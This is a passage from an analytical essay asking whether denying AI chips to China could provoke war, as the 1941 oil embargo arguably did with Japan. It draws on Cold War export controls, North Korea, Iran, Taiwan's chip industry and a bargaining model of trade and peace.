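Barnhart's history of the army's search for self-sufficiency suggests that Japan was heading for war before the embargo. The army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics in December 1940, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto started planning the Pearl Harbor attack soon afterwards. Nakagawa also puts the points of no return before the embargo, in September 1940, when Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy, and June 1941, when Germany attacked the Soviet Union, though Nakagawa's argument is mainly about Roosevelt's resolve. In a review in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), Benjamin Fordham adds that assassinations had helped to produce an uncompromising group of leaders in Tokyo, and suggests that other leaders might have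 chosen differently.

Japan's preparations for war did not mean it had decided to fight, however. Even after the freeze, Nagano advised the emperor to drop the alliance with Germany and reach an agreement with the United States. By September he was arguing for war, and soon. The shrinking oil supply is the most obvious reason for the change, since the naval forecasts had already been poor for a year.

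Miller's account puts more weight on officials who turned Roosevelt's limited pressure into a full embargo. This explains the embargo in August well, but Roosevelt had more than two months afterwards to let some oil through. Frank argues in *The Path Through the Soviet Union and China to Pearl Harbor* that Roosevelt kept the embargo on purpose. Roosevelt and Churchill had just begun to believe that the Soviet Union might survive the German invasion. A Japanese attack from the east could have defeated it, and the war in China was the main obstacle to such an attack. On this view, Roosevelt could not abandon China to get a deal with Japan.

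Historians also disagree about whether the two sides missed a deal. Record criticises the United States for insisting that Japan leave China, a country it had never been prepared to fight for, when it might have traded oil for a Japanese withdrawal from southern Indochina. Japan's envoys in Washington proposed almost exactly that trade on 18 November. Frank points out that Tokyo rebuked them and ordered the offer withdrawn because it did not require the United States to abandon China. That makes a lasting settlement look very unlikely.

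The confrontation might still have been delayed by a few months. The historian Jonathan Utley, quoted by Bloomberg Opinion, believed that if it had been put off until spring 1942, it "might have been avoided indefinitely". By then American forces would have been stronger and a German victory less likely. Japan's own planners thought March would be too late.

The embargo therefore seems to have been necessary for a war in December 1941 but not enough to cause one. If the oil had kept flowing, the naval balance would still have given Japan a reason to hurry. But the navy, which had the most respect for American power, would have had much less reason to support an attack. If Japan had been willing to leave China, the embargo could have ended without a war.

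### Are chips like oil?

Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, told an audience in October 2023 that "Chips is like oil back then" (Pringle, *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*, 2023). Others had already made the comparison. The Washington Examiner column *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* called the October 2022 controls necessary but dangerous because of this parallel. Copeland wrote that China's hopes of catching up depended on Taiwanese chips just as Japan's position had depended on oil.

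| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when supply stops | Stocks run out within about two years | Existing chips keep working, but growth slows |
| What the sender wants | Withdrawal from China and Indochina, and a break with Germany | To keep China behind, with no single demand |
| Trade lost | Half to three-quarters | A small part |
| Other sources | Almost none without conquest | Home production, smuggling and some legal imports |
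| Means of retaliation | Silk | Rare earths and other minerals |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Both sides |

Japan's fleet could not leave port without fuel, so the country's leaders could estimate from their oil stocks roughly when they would lose the ability to fight at all. A ban on accelerators does not create a similar deadline for China, because the chips it already has keep working.

Japan could also get the oil it needed by conquest, since, as War on the Rocks points out, taking the territory meant capturing the resource. Japan took the Indies early in 1942, and for two years it got more oil from them than Suzuki had forecast, until American submarines sank too many of its tankers. A conqueror would find it much harder to use captured chip plants, because they depend on foreign suppliers.

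The American demands of 1941 were also harder to accept than the chip controls. Nearly 200,000 Japanese soldiers had died in China, and Tojo would not tell the army that it had to leave. The chip controls do not require China to give up any territory, so its leaders can tolerate them without publicly surrendering.

China also has much better alternatives to war than Japan had. Japan's strongest export was silk, which Acheson turned down. China has already won concessions by restricting rare earths. Fishman compares China's near-monopoly in refining them with Nvidia's share of more than 85 per cent of the AI chip market.

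Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive, but 1941 is a warning against relying on fear of destruction alone to prevent it. ThePrint's *Western sanctions hurting China's semiconductor goals* argues that leaders may still gamble on war if they see certain defeat as the alternative. Japan's leaders did, but they were counting on a limited war that would end in a settlement. China's leaders would have to consider that a losing war could turn nuclear.

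These differences make the oil embargo a poor guide to the current chip controls. The closest match to the 1941 freeze would be a freeze on China's dollars, because Washington stopped the oil and most of its other trade with Japan by freezing Japan's dollars. Copeland thinks sanctions as broad as those on Russia would devastate China's economy, and they would also remove much of China's reason to stay at peace.

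Japan's naval forecast is a better parallel for AI chips than its oil stocks. Chinese planners who expect American computing power to grow much faster than their own could conclude, as Japan's admirals did, that their position will never be better than it is now. The historian Nicholas Mulder calls this feeling "temporal claustrophobia" in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, which also discusses parallels with the chip controls.

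American officials could also repeat some of the mistakes of 1941. Barnhart found that the prevailing view in the State Department for a decade was that Japan would never risk a war that would ruin its economy. Acheson thought "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Japan attacked anyway, and the result was disastrous for it. Acheson and his colleagues also did not approve payments, which made the policy much harsher than the president intended. Commerce Department officials have similar power when they review chip licences case by case, though a few weeks' delay in a chip shipment does far less damage than a few weeks without oil.

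## What happened when other states were put under pressure?

Unlike Japan, none of the states described here responded to a cut-off by starting a major war within months. The Soviet Union lived under a Western technology embargo for more than four decades without attacking the countries that imposed it. North Korea built nuclear weapons. Iran's case did end in a major war, but Israel and the United States started it by attacking Iran. Germany is the closest match to Japan, because fear of a blockade influenced where and when Hitler fought, though he wanted an empire anyway. Statistical studies find more military disputes after sanctions, but it is hard to tell from them how many the sanctions caused.

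### Italy and Germany between the wars

During the First World War, Britain and France blockaded Germany and its allies. Hunger and illness caused by the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in central Europe, according to *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions* (Farrell, 2022). Both sides came to believe the blockade had decided the war. The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, therefore made economic isolation its main weapon. Article 16 of its covenant required members to cut off all trade and finance with any member that broke the covenant by going to war. The threat worked on small states, deterring Yugoslavia from fighting Albania in 1921 and Greece from continuing a border war with Bulgaria in 1925.

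Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* that the threat had the opposite effect on stronger states. Italy, Germany and Japan remembered the blockade, expected another one, and tried to become self-sufficient, a policy known as autarky. They lacked oil, ores or food at home, which gave them another reason to conquer places that had them.

Italy was the only large state the League sanctioned. After it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, 52 of the League's 58 members banned some exports to Italy and stopped buying Italian goods, so that Italy would run out of gold and foreign currency. They did not cut off its oil. The Italian economy suffered, but the army used chemical weapons and took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, before the shortage of money could stop it. The League lifted its sanctions in July.

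Jentleson (2022), in a review of Mulder's book, doubts that fear of sanctions did much to cause the invasion, since Mussolini had wanted an empire from the time he took power. Mulder's evidence includes Italy's effort to grow its own food, which eventually supplied 94 per cent of what it ate. But Italy was also short of foreign currency and would have cut imports even without the League. Welk (1937), in *League sanctions and foreign trade restrictions in Italy*, traced its import licences and currency controls to 1934, when the Depression had shrunk its exports.

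Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. If he meant it, the harshest sanction available would have made him retreat rather than widen the war. But an embargo might not have fully cut off Italy's oil, because the United States was outside the League of Nations and could have kept selling it. *1935 sanctions against Italy* examined embargoes on both coal and oil, and calculated from industrial records that Italian factories could have survived a coal embargo with German help.

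The League never imposed sanctions on Germany, but German leaders expected them and prepared. Hermann Göring took charge of raw materials in April 1936, while the League's sanctions on Italy were still in force, and Hitler announced the Four Year Plan in September, two months after they were lifted. By then, German officials had had plenty of time to learn from Italy's experience. In his ChinaTalk interview, Mulder places the plan's launch slightly earlier, while the sanctions were still in force. Göring, who ran the plan, wanted Germany to be independent of foreign fuel within 18 months and ready for a war of conquest within four years. In 1939 Hitler reportedly told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine "so that they cannot again starve us out like in the last war".

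In *Hitler's Master Plan*, the historian Hillgruber finds the outline of Hitler's programme in *Mein Kampf*, written in the 1920s: an empire in eastern Europe first, then colonies and an Atlantic fleet. Hitler therefore did not get these aims from the League's later treatment of Italy, though he could have got some of them from the First World War blockade. Liane Hewitt writes in Schaefer, Coates and colleagues' *Book Forum* (2022) that German interest in a self-sufficient central European bloc grew rapidly during that blockade, after a bestselling book by the politician Friedrich Naumann. Mulder replied that his own book does not fully cover this older tradition, but that German policy in the 1930s was not simply an application of it.

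Other historians put less weight on blockades. Maiolo argues in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order* that the victors of 1918 relied on a healthy world economy to preserve their supremacy, and that the Depression destroyed this arrangement. A global arms race then made the 1930s much more dangerous.

Harrison (2023), another review of *The Economic Weapon*, gives the most convincing account. Germany, Italy and Japan already wanted to change borders and take colonies, and they expected sanctions if they tried. They prepared by making more war materials at home, choosing targets that had food and fuel, and planning for quick victories. Fear of sanctions therefore shaped their wars more than it made them want to fight. Mulder makes a similar claim in a passage quoted in the review *Nicholas Mulder, The Economic Weapon*, where he describes the turn to autarky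 as driven only "in part" by "blockade-phobia".

### The Soviet Union under CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of controlled goods, including computers, telephone systems and metalworking machines, and each government enforced the lists at home. They disbanded CoCom in 1994.

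The Soviet Union lost less to CoCom than Japan did to the freeze of 1941, because it had its own oil and ores and Stalin had chosen to keep his bloc apart from the Western economy. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) describes that choice as a kind of export control in itself. Campos, Heid and Timini (2024) estimate that the barriers between the two blocs, at their height in 1951, restricted trade as much as a 48 per cent tariff would have.

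The Soviet Union lacked the newest technology and set out to steal it. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), the KGB created a special directorate for this in 1963. By the early 1980s it had about 1,000 officers working on foreign technology, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired.

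Soviet buyers also found companies willing to cheat. The best-known case involved Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state. CoCom banned sales of machine tools with three or more axes, the directions in which a machine can independently move or turn the tool. A machine with more axes can cut the curved surface of a propeller blade more smoothly, which makes a submarine quieter.

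In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB bought four nine-axis machine tools from Toshiba Machine for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller nine metres across. They went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that they were a permitted two-axis model. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and told the Norwegian government that the controls were for less advanced machines. In 1983 Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment.

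The affair became public in 1987 and caused outrage in Washington, where a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of the cameras. Estimates of the harm to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* explains that a widely quoted figure of $30 billion assumed the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, a Norwegian inquiry found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. It is therefore hard to say how much Toshiba's eight machines contributed to quieter Soviet submarines.

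American officials made several estimates of how far behind the Soviet Union was.

| Estimate by | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, head of export controls at the Pentagon | 1978 | Controls contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years |
| US Defense Department, using documents from a KGB source | 1980s | The American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s |
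| CIA | 1986 | The Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind, with export controls only "possibly" a cause |

The two later figures may differ because stolen chips can close the gap in weapons without helping a country make its own chips. None of the estimates isolates the effect of the embargo, which would require knowing how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without it. Soviet industry also made poor use of technology it bought legally. Merton cites a 1975 survey which found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Learning to use new equipment could make factory managers miss their production quotas.

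Opinions on how well CoCom worked still vary widely. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked for all practical purposes. Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025) relays a similar argument by Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore, who point out that the Soviet Union never fully evaded the controls. The economist Philip Hanson, whom Lind and Mastanduno treat as the authority, wrote only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet military. Hanson's cautious view fits the evidence best. CoCom seems to have set the Soviet Union back some years, though less than its own economic system did.

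The Soviet Union invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan in these years to keep friendly governments in power, not to obtain technology. Its leaders became more fearful as their country fell behind. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and in November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials. Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. New American missiles in Europe probably frightened Moscow more than the lack of computers did. The Soviet Union also had no equivalent of the Dutch East Indies to seize, because attacking NATO to get Western factories would have risked a nuclear war.

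### Why China may be a harder target

One of three lessons Lind and Mastanduno draw from CoCom is that control lists grow. Officials found it hard to separate civilian from military technology, presidents added controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress attacked any sale that looked careless. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still trying to restrict personal computers sold all over the world. A long list gives officials more licences to process and allies more reasons to cheat. By the 1970s CoCom members were requesting thousands of exceptions a year.

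A determined target gets much of the technology despite the controls, as the Soviet Union did through the KGB, so the effect of the controls depends heavily on whether the target's companies can use what it gets.

The last lesson is that allies may refuse to go along with an embargo. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close friend of President Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to honour their contracts despite the American embargo.

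According to the study, all three problems will probably be worse with China. Chinese companies compete on world markets and have absorbed and improved on foreign technology in solar panels, batteries and telecoms. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, while China is a leading customer of most countries that supply chipmaking technology. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals, and it threatens the Netherlands and Germany much less directly than the Soviet army did. Because the allies now announce controls separately, Chinese firms have been able to stockpile machines after Washington acted and before its partners did.

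Most of this is persuasive, especially on the allies, but the study is weaker when it treats DeepSeek's success as evidence that the chip controls were failing, because DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips. CoCom had no chokepoint as narrow as ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, since dozens of companies could make a good milling machine. It may therefore be harder to keep technology from China than it was from the Soviet Union, except for a few machines that may be easier to withhold.

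A state that can adapt to pressure is also less likely to become desperate. If Lind and Mastanduno are right that Chinese industry can work around the controls, China has less reason to fight over them.

### North Korea

In 1994, when Washington was seeking UN sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme, North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. The two governments instead made a deal that froze North Korea's main nuclear site until the agreement broke down in 2002. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and North Korea did not go to war. In 2016 and 2017 the council went much further, banning most North Korean exports and limiting the country's oil imports.

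North Korea's leaders seem to have feared an American attack more than losing trade, and they saw nuclear weapons as the way to deter an attack. By the end of 2017 they had carried out six nuclear tests and launched a missile that could probably reach the American mainland. Jentleson notes that the sanctions were costly but the weapons programme kept growing. The sanctions can't have caused the programme, since the Security Council imposed them in response to it.

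Sanctions did give North Korea a reason to bargain. At the 2019 Hanoi summit, Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear complex if the UN lifted its most damaging sanctions. President Trump wanted him to give up more, and the talks failed.

North Korea has also used force on a small scale. In March 2010 an explosion sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. That November its artillery shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Both incidents happened near a disputed sea border, and neither was obviously connected to sanctions. In 2024 North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for Russia against Ukraine. Outside governments believe it received oil, money and military technology in return, so the deployment was partly a way around the sanctions.

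North Korea never became as isolated as Japan had been, because China was willing to trade with it. Beijing voted for the UN sanctions but never enforced them strictly enough to risk North Korea's collapse.

### Iran

Under a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018.

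| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | United States | Leaves the deal and begins restoring its sanctions |
| May 2019 | Iran | Announces that it will stop observing some of the deal's limits |
| June 2019 | Iran | Shoots down an American drone |
| September 2019 | Disputed | Drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants. Yemen's Houthi movement claims the attack, but Washington blames Iran |
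| January 2020 | United States, then Iran | An American strike kills the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran fires missiles at bases in Iraq that house American troops |
| April 2021 | Iran | Begins enriching uranium to 60 per cent |
| April 2024 | Israel, then Iran | Israel bombs an Iranian consular building in Damascus. Iran fires drones and missiles at Israel |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Israel attacks Iran, and the United States bombs three nuclear sites. Iran fires missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |
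| September 2025 | United Nations | Restores the sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 deal |
| February 2026 | United States and Israel | Attack Iran, starting a new war |

The renewed American sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy. Jentleson reports that oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day to less than 300,000 and that the economy shrank by about 10 per cent. The Trump administration demanded a much broader deal, but Iran refused to negotiate on those terms. It waited a year, hoping Europe would provide some relief, and then began to increase the pressure on its opponents step by step, staying well short of war.

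This partly supports the warning about cornered adversaries, because Iran became more aggressive after it lost its oil income. But Israel and the United States, not Iran, started the wars of 2025 and 2026, and both said they had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Sanctions probably contributed indirectly. After the United States abandoned the nuclear deal, Iran expanded the programme that the deal had limited, and its enemies launched a preventive war partly because of that programme.

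Sanctions were only one cause. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 made Israeli leaders less willing to live with threats. By 2025 Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, so an attack on Iran looked less risky than it had for decades.

### Do sanctions lead to military disputes?

Political scientists have tried to answer this question with large datasets, usually counting militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from the seizure of a fishing boat to war. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict* (2007), David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher found that sanctions raised the probability of military force by as much as six times.

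Disputes are rare, so even a sixfold increase leaves them unlikely. If two states normally had a 0.5 per cent chance of a dispute in a given year, that chance would rise to 3 per cent. Lektzian and Sprecher explain the result mainly by the behaviour of the states that impose sanctions. A democratic government that imposes sanctions commits itself publicly and may turn to force if they fail. The finding is therefore weak evidence that desperate targets attack.

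The bigger difficulty is that disputes also cause sanctions. The League sanctioned Italy after it invaded Ethiopia, and the allies sanctioned Russia after it invaded Ukraine. ChinaTalk notes that in the Cold War the United States and its allies imposed a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union because China was fighting them in Korea. Hostility can also lead to both sanctions and disputes without either causing the other. In the invented example below, hostile pairs of states have a 10 per cent chance of a dispute and friendly pairs a 1 per cent chance, with or without sanctions.

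| | Hostile pairs | Friendly pairs | All pairs | Disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 500 | 100 | 600 | 51 | 8.5% |
| Without sanctions | 500 | 8,900 | 9,400 | 139 | 1.5% |

Disputes are almost six times as common between pairs of states with sanctions as between pairs without them, because most of the pairs with sanctions were already hostile. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing states with similar alliances, trade and military strength, but none of these factors is a very good measure of hostility.

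Later research on the years 1945 to 2001 estimated both effects together and found that sanctions and military conflict each made the other more likely. The result held with other lists of sanctions. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but separating the two effects properly requires a factor that makes sanctions more likely without affecting the risk of conflict in any other way. Such a factor is hard to find because governments usually impose sanctions when relations are getting worse.

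Isolation may be more dangerous once a war has begun. *Desperate Measures* (2020) finds that states cut off from trade during a war tend to choose riskier strategies, often attacks that widen the war, and frequently lose. This happened whether or not they had traded heavily beforehand. In 1917, for example, Germany began sinking neutral ships without warning to try to starve Britain into surrender, which brought the United States into the war.

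### What separates the violent cases from the others?

| Target | What it lost or feared losing | What it expected | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Oil and most of its trade | To run out of oil and fall behind at sea | Attacked the United States, Britain and the Dutch East Indies |
| Italy | Export income and some imports | Possibly an oil embargo | Finished the war it had already begun |
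| Germany | Access to the sea in a future war | Another blockade | Rearmed, then conquered much of Europe |
| Soviet Union | Advanced technology | To fall further behind | Stole, smuggled and copied |
| North Korea | Most legal trade | An American attack | Built nuclear weapons and made small attacks on South Korea |
| Iran | Oil income and access to banks | More pressure unless it raised the cost | Enriched more uranium and made limited attacks, before others attacked it |

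Japan, Italy and Germany already wanted territory before anyone cut off their trade, and all three thought they could win quickly. Germany and Japan could hope to capture the food, oil or ores they needed, and none of their opponents had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could not have captured Western technology without risking its own destruction. North Korea and Iran could not have regained their lost trade by invading anyone.

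China resembles the Soviet Union in having nuclear weapons and Japan in claiming territory it doesn't control. Nobody can tell from these six cases which resemblance matters more. The three states that fought major wars of conquest were all dictatorships with territorial ambitions in the 1930s, before nuclear weapons existed, so we can't separate the effects of ideology, ambition and nuclear weapons. Six cases are too few to separate even four yes-or-no features, which can combine in 16 ways.

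These cases are also a biased sample, because wars attract more attention than cases in which a state put up with an embargo or, like Libya, gave in. Suppose that 100 states lose important supplies and ten of them go to war. If historians study all ten wars but only nine of the 90 peaceful cases, more than half of the cases they study will end in war, although the true rate is one in ten.

A fairer study would begin with every state that lost a large share of an important import, whatever happened afterwards. Researchers would record whether each state wanted territory, could seize what it lacked and faced a nuclear-armed opponent, and only then record whether it fought. The list of nuclear-armed states that faced technology embargoes would still be very short, consisting mainly of the Soviet Union, Russia, China, North Korea, India and Pakistan.

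## Does chip denial make a war over Taiwan more likely?

Chip denial probably has only a small effect on the risk of war over Taiwan, and it could push that risk either way. It could raise the risk by leaving China with less to lose when Taiwanese factories stop, or by leading Beijing to see those factories as worth capturing. It could lower the risk by weakening China's armed forces, or by keeping Chinese industry dependent on foreign suppliers who would cut it off after an attack. The argument about capturing the factories is the least convincing of these, because the factories could not run for long without American, Dutch, German and Japanese help, and because Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the island's chip industry.

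### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison argued in 2000 that technology exports protected Taiwan as a "silicon shield", according to the online magazine Domino Theory. He reasoned that the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China stop Taiwan's exports of computer hardware. Later versions of the argument add that China needs Taiwanese chips too, so an attack would damage China's own economy.

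Export controls weaken the argument that China's need for TSMC's chips deters it from attacking Taiwan. A Chinese company that is barred from buying TSMC's best AI chips loses nothing more if TSMC stops making them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that a halt in TSMC's production could now even help China by slowing American AI. Nvidia depends on TSMC far more than Huawei now does. TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona, but many of its chips still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan before 2030, so China would do the most damage to American AI by acting before then.

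China still buys a lot from Taiwan. Its companies can legally order phone processors and other ordinary chips there, and its factories put Taiwanese chips into phones and computers sold worldwide. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) cites an industry study which estimated that a year without Taiwanese foundries would cost electronics makers worldwide $490 billion in revenue, and much of that loss would fall on factories in China.

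The $490 billion loss is small next to the cost of a war. McCallion also cites a 2016 RAND study, which estimated that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 per cent. A quarter of China's 2021 output was about $4.4 trillion, so even if China bore the entire $490 billion, that loss would be only about a ninth as large. McCallion concludes that a government willing to fight the United States for Taiwan would not stop because of chips, while a government that cared mainly about economic costs would wait until it could make its own. If that is right, the shield never protected Taiwan much, and export controls cannot have made war much more likely by weakening it.

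Some Taiwanese officials are also sceptical. The deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, told Foreign Policy, "I'm not a true believer in the silicon shield," and added that geography, values and democracy had made Taiwan important before semiconductors did.

America's need for Taiwanese chips could shrink as well, though more because of new factories than export controls. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in the United States, and the Commerce Department wants 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to be located there. Domino Theory warns that Washington might then tolerate losing Taiwan's factories, which could tempt Beijing to test whether the United States would fight. America's dependence will take years to fall, since TSMC still plans to keep most of its leading-edge production in Taiwan.

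### Could China run a captured factory?

In May 2022 Chen Wenling, then chief economist at a think tank under China's economic planning agency, said "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, America's two-generation lead in chips could become a two-generation deficit.

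To make use of TSMC, China would need to capture its factories undamaged, persuade the engineers to stay, and replace everything that foreign suppliers provide.

| What a leading-edge factory needs | Main sources | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, spare parts and servicing | ASML, with lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss in Germany | The best production lines stop as machines fail |
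| Other chipmaking and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, among others | Output falls as parts wear out |
| Light-sensitive coatings and other special chemicals | Japan | The factory cannot print patterns |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens | Customers struggle to design new chips |
| Experienced engineers | Taiwan and the foreign suppliers | Defects rise and repairs take longer |

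The factories might also stop before Chinese troops reached them. A commission that advises the US Congress on China warned in 2021 that a sudden shutdown would damage equipment that would take months or years to repair or replace. China could not easily copy the missing parts. ASML says it uses more than 100,000 components, many from a single supplier.

An occupier could still take machines apart to study them, question engineers, and run some older lines with Chinese equipment. But China can already make older chips at home, and it can recruit Taiwanese engineers without a war.

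*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) mentions reports that ASML and TSMC can remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines if China invades. These reports deserve only modest weight because, without technical details, outsiders cannot tell whether an occupier could prevent the shutdown by disconnecting the machines first, or how long repairs would take. The machines would also eventually fail without parts and servicing, so remote disabling would mainly deny the occupier the weeks or months of production that existing stocks might allow.

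None of this would stop an attacker that wanted to deprive the United States of chips. If China only wanted to halt production, remote disabling would help it do so.

### The supply network as a deterrent

Pham and Scholten argue that the whole chip supply network makes invading Taiwan unattractive to China, and that the usual account of the silicon shield misses this. If TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, they think, China would have a strong reason to seize it. They call the network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

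*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) examines whether international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that records the features of each case and looks for combinations that regularly accompany a given result. If 18 of 20 crises with the same combination did not escalate, that combination would have a consistency of 90 per cent. An earlier conference version, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), introduced the feature most relevant here: whether the goods that two countries trade contain inputs from elsewhere. The 2026 study concludes that such trade generally restrains conflict and should do so more than ordinary trade, because a conqueror cannot seize the foreign inputs. It also warns that moving production home could make conflict more likely.

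This kind of analysis can reveal a pattern, but it does not measure how much a supply chain lowers the risk of war. Shared supply chains may also be partly a result of peace, because companies avoid spreading production across countries they expect to fight each other.

The theory explains why capturing TSMC would be pointless better than it explains why China would keep the peace. If TSMC's factories could not run after being captured, China would have one less reason to attack. But the supply network gives China a reason not to attack only if China now gets something from it that it would lose in a war.

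Pham and Scholten therefore worry that export controls reduce what China would lose in a war by forcing it to replace foreign suppliers in peacetime. They accept that this argument depends on when war is most likely. The technological lead that controls preserve may matter more than keeping China dependent if the risk is highest in the next few years, but dependence matters more if the risk is spread over decades.

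### A model of trade and war

In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) try to measure how trade affects the chance that two rivals settle a dispute. In their model, each leader privately knows what a war would cost their own side and announces a figure for that cost. A leader who announces a negative figure is claiming to prefer war. The side that announces the higher cost makes a concession worth half the difference, so both have a reason to understate their costs. If the two figures add up to less than zero, the talks fail and the countries fight.

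The chance of peace, *s*, is then

*s* = ((*C*₁ + *C*₂) / *N*)², up to a maximum of 1

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the opportunity costs of war, meaning the consumption each country expects to give up by fighting. *N* is a noise term that measures how uncertain each side is about the other's private costs. The square comes from comparing the areas of two triangles. On a graph, the possible pairs of private costs fill a triangle, and the pairs that lead to peace fill a smaller triangle of the same shape in one corner. The smaller triangle's sides are (*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*N* times as long as the larger one's, so its share of the area is that ratio squared.

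| Combined cost of war, as a share of *N* | Chance of peace |
|---|---|
| 105% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 97% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% |

The chance of peace depends only on the two sides' combined losses from a war. A country that would lose less in a war can therefore make war more likely, even if it does not want to start one, because it will concede less in negotiations.

#### Ukraine and Russia

In their 2026 study of Ukraine, Mayer and colleagues assume that peace with Russia was certain in 1995, shortly after Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons in return for security assurances. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia and bought more from the European Union. In the model, this shift in trade reduced what Ukraine would lose in a full-scale war by nearly two percentage points of consumption, but raised the chance of war by more than five points,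 leaving the chance of peace in 2021 at 94 per cent.

In the model, if Western governments had credibly threatened in 2021 to impose their 2022 sanctions if Russia invaded, the chance of peace would have risen to 97.5 per cent. Threatening the broader sanctions in force by 2024 would have raised it to nearly 100 per cent. But imposing the same sanctions in 2021 whatever Russia did would have slightly lowered the chance of peace, because Russia would already have lost the trade and had less to lose by fighting.

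This is a weak guide to what would really have happened, for two reasons. First, the estimated cost of war is based partly on casualties that Russia and Ukraine had suffered by 2025, while Vladimir Putin probably expected a short and cheap campaign. Second, Western leaders did threaten severe sanctions in the months before the invasion, so the result depends on Putin believing a much more specific threat than the one he received.

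#### The United States and China

The earlier paper estimates that a war would reduce consumption in the United States and China by about 14 per cent each. Most of that loss comes from an assumed 13 per cent fall in output. Lost trade accounts for only about 1.3 percentage points of the American figure.

In a further simulation, Chinese goods become 25 per cent more expensive to import into the United States. American imports from China fall by about two-thirds, from $556 billion to $192 billion, and the chance of peace falls by about three percentage points. In the podcast *The Safety Paradox* (Phillips and Méjean, 2026), Méjean estimates that an extra 20 points of tariffs, roughly what the first Trump administration added, raises the chance of war by 2 per cent.

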